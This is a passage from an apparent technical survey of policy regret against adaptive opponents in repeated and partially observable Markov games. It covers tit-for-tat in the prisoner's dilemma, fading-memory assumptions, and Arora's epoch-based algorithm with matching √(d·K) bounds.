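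The motivating example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn 0.6 if both cooperate and only 0.2 if both defect. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's last action, so two such players cooperate forever. Each has external regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because external regret holds the partner's actions fixed, and defecting against constant cooperation would have earned more in every round. But a player who always defected would have gained only in the first round, since the partner would have defected from then on.

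Tit-for-tat depends only on the previous round, but a single defection can still have lasting effects. If two players both use tit-for-tat and one defects once by mistake, they take turns defecting forever. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues therefore argue that, for repeated games, it is too restrictive to assume that only a limited number of the learner's past actions affect the opponent.

Against unrestricted strategies, regret under their measure can still grow linearly with the number of rounds. They prove that low regret requires that the comparison strategies don't change too quickly and that both they and the opponent have imperfect memory. Limiting memory to the last m rounds isn't enough, even with m = 1, because a player can use its latest action to remember something that happened long before.

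An alternative is to assume that the opponent's memory fades. Given the last j rounds, a change in the earlier history can then lower the probability of any action by at most a fraction γ^(j+1), for some γ below 1. With γ = ½ and j = 9, that is about 0.1 per cent. The condition rules out the reacting opponent in the two-stage example and exact tit-for-tat, which cooperates with probability 1 after some histories and 0 after others. Versions of both that occasionally act at random satisfy it.

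If the opponent's strategy also changes slowly, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues can treat the recent history as the state of a Markov game and bring the average regret close to 0. In the two-stage example, the only relevant history is the learner's last opening, so this benchmark is easy to reach once the learner knows what the opponent is reacting to.

### Hidden states

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the √K rate to games in which both players see only signals about the state. The opponent again has a memory of m episodes and follows a fixed rule. In place of the consistency condition, its reply at each step must change smoothly with the action it would expect from the learner at that step, given what it has seen. Short sequences of the learner's observations must also reveal enough about the hidden state to tell different models of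 the game apart.

The learner divides the episodes into epochs and plays one policy in each:

1. It finds the models of the game and the opponent that fit all the data so far, and picks the policy with the highest value in any of them.
2. It plays this policy for m − 1 episodes without using the data, so that the opponent's reply settles.
3. It then plays the policy for up to 2ᵉ more episodes, where e is the number of the epoch, and stops early if the new data contradict the chosen model.

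The learner must be able to stop a policy early because it deliberately picks policies it may know little about, and could otherwise keep a bad one for a large share of all episodes. Arora gives a game that meets all the assumptions but where a fixed schedule has an expected policy regret of at least K/4.

With the check, policy regret is of order √(d·K) for a fixed game, up to logarithmic factors. The Eluder dimension d measures how often a learner's model can fit all the earlier policies and still be wrong about a new one. Arora also proves that no algorithm can do better than order √(d·K) in general. In the proof, the learner picks one of d routes, one of which gives a reward slightly more often than the others, and the opponent does the same thing in every episode. The only difficulty is finding the best route, so opponents who react under these conditions don't worsen the growth in K.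 The upper and lower bounds match only in d and K, and the dependence on the horizon and on m remains open.

The method also works when the opponent never fully forgets past episodes but multiplies their weights by a constant factor after each new episode. If that factor is 0.9, the learner needs about 145 settling-in episodes per epoch in a run of one million episodes.

Like consistency, the smoothness condition excludes opponents who plan ahead, because it requires the opponent to reply the same way now to two learner policies that differ only at later steps. It also excludes exact best responses even in a single step, since those jump between actions when the learner's mixture crosses a threshold. Some such condition is unavoidable. Arora cites a 2025 counterexample by Sang and Nguyen-Tang in which no learner can keep policy regret growing more slowly than K, even though the observations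 are informative and the opponent has limited memory and a fixed rule.

For games with finitely many states, the bound on d grows exponentially with the number of observations needed to tell models apart. If each player can receive ten signals at each step and revealing the state takes two steps, the signals alone contribute a factor of 10,000. Choosing the policy for each epoch is also computationally hard, since planning with hidden states is difficult even when the model is known.
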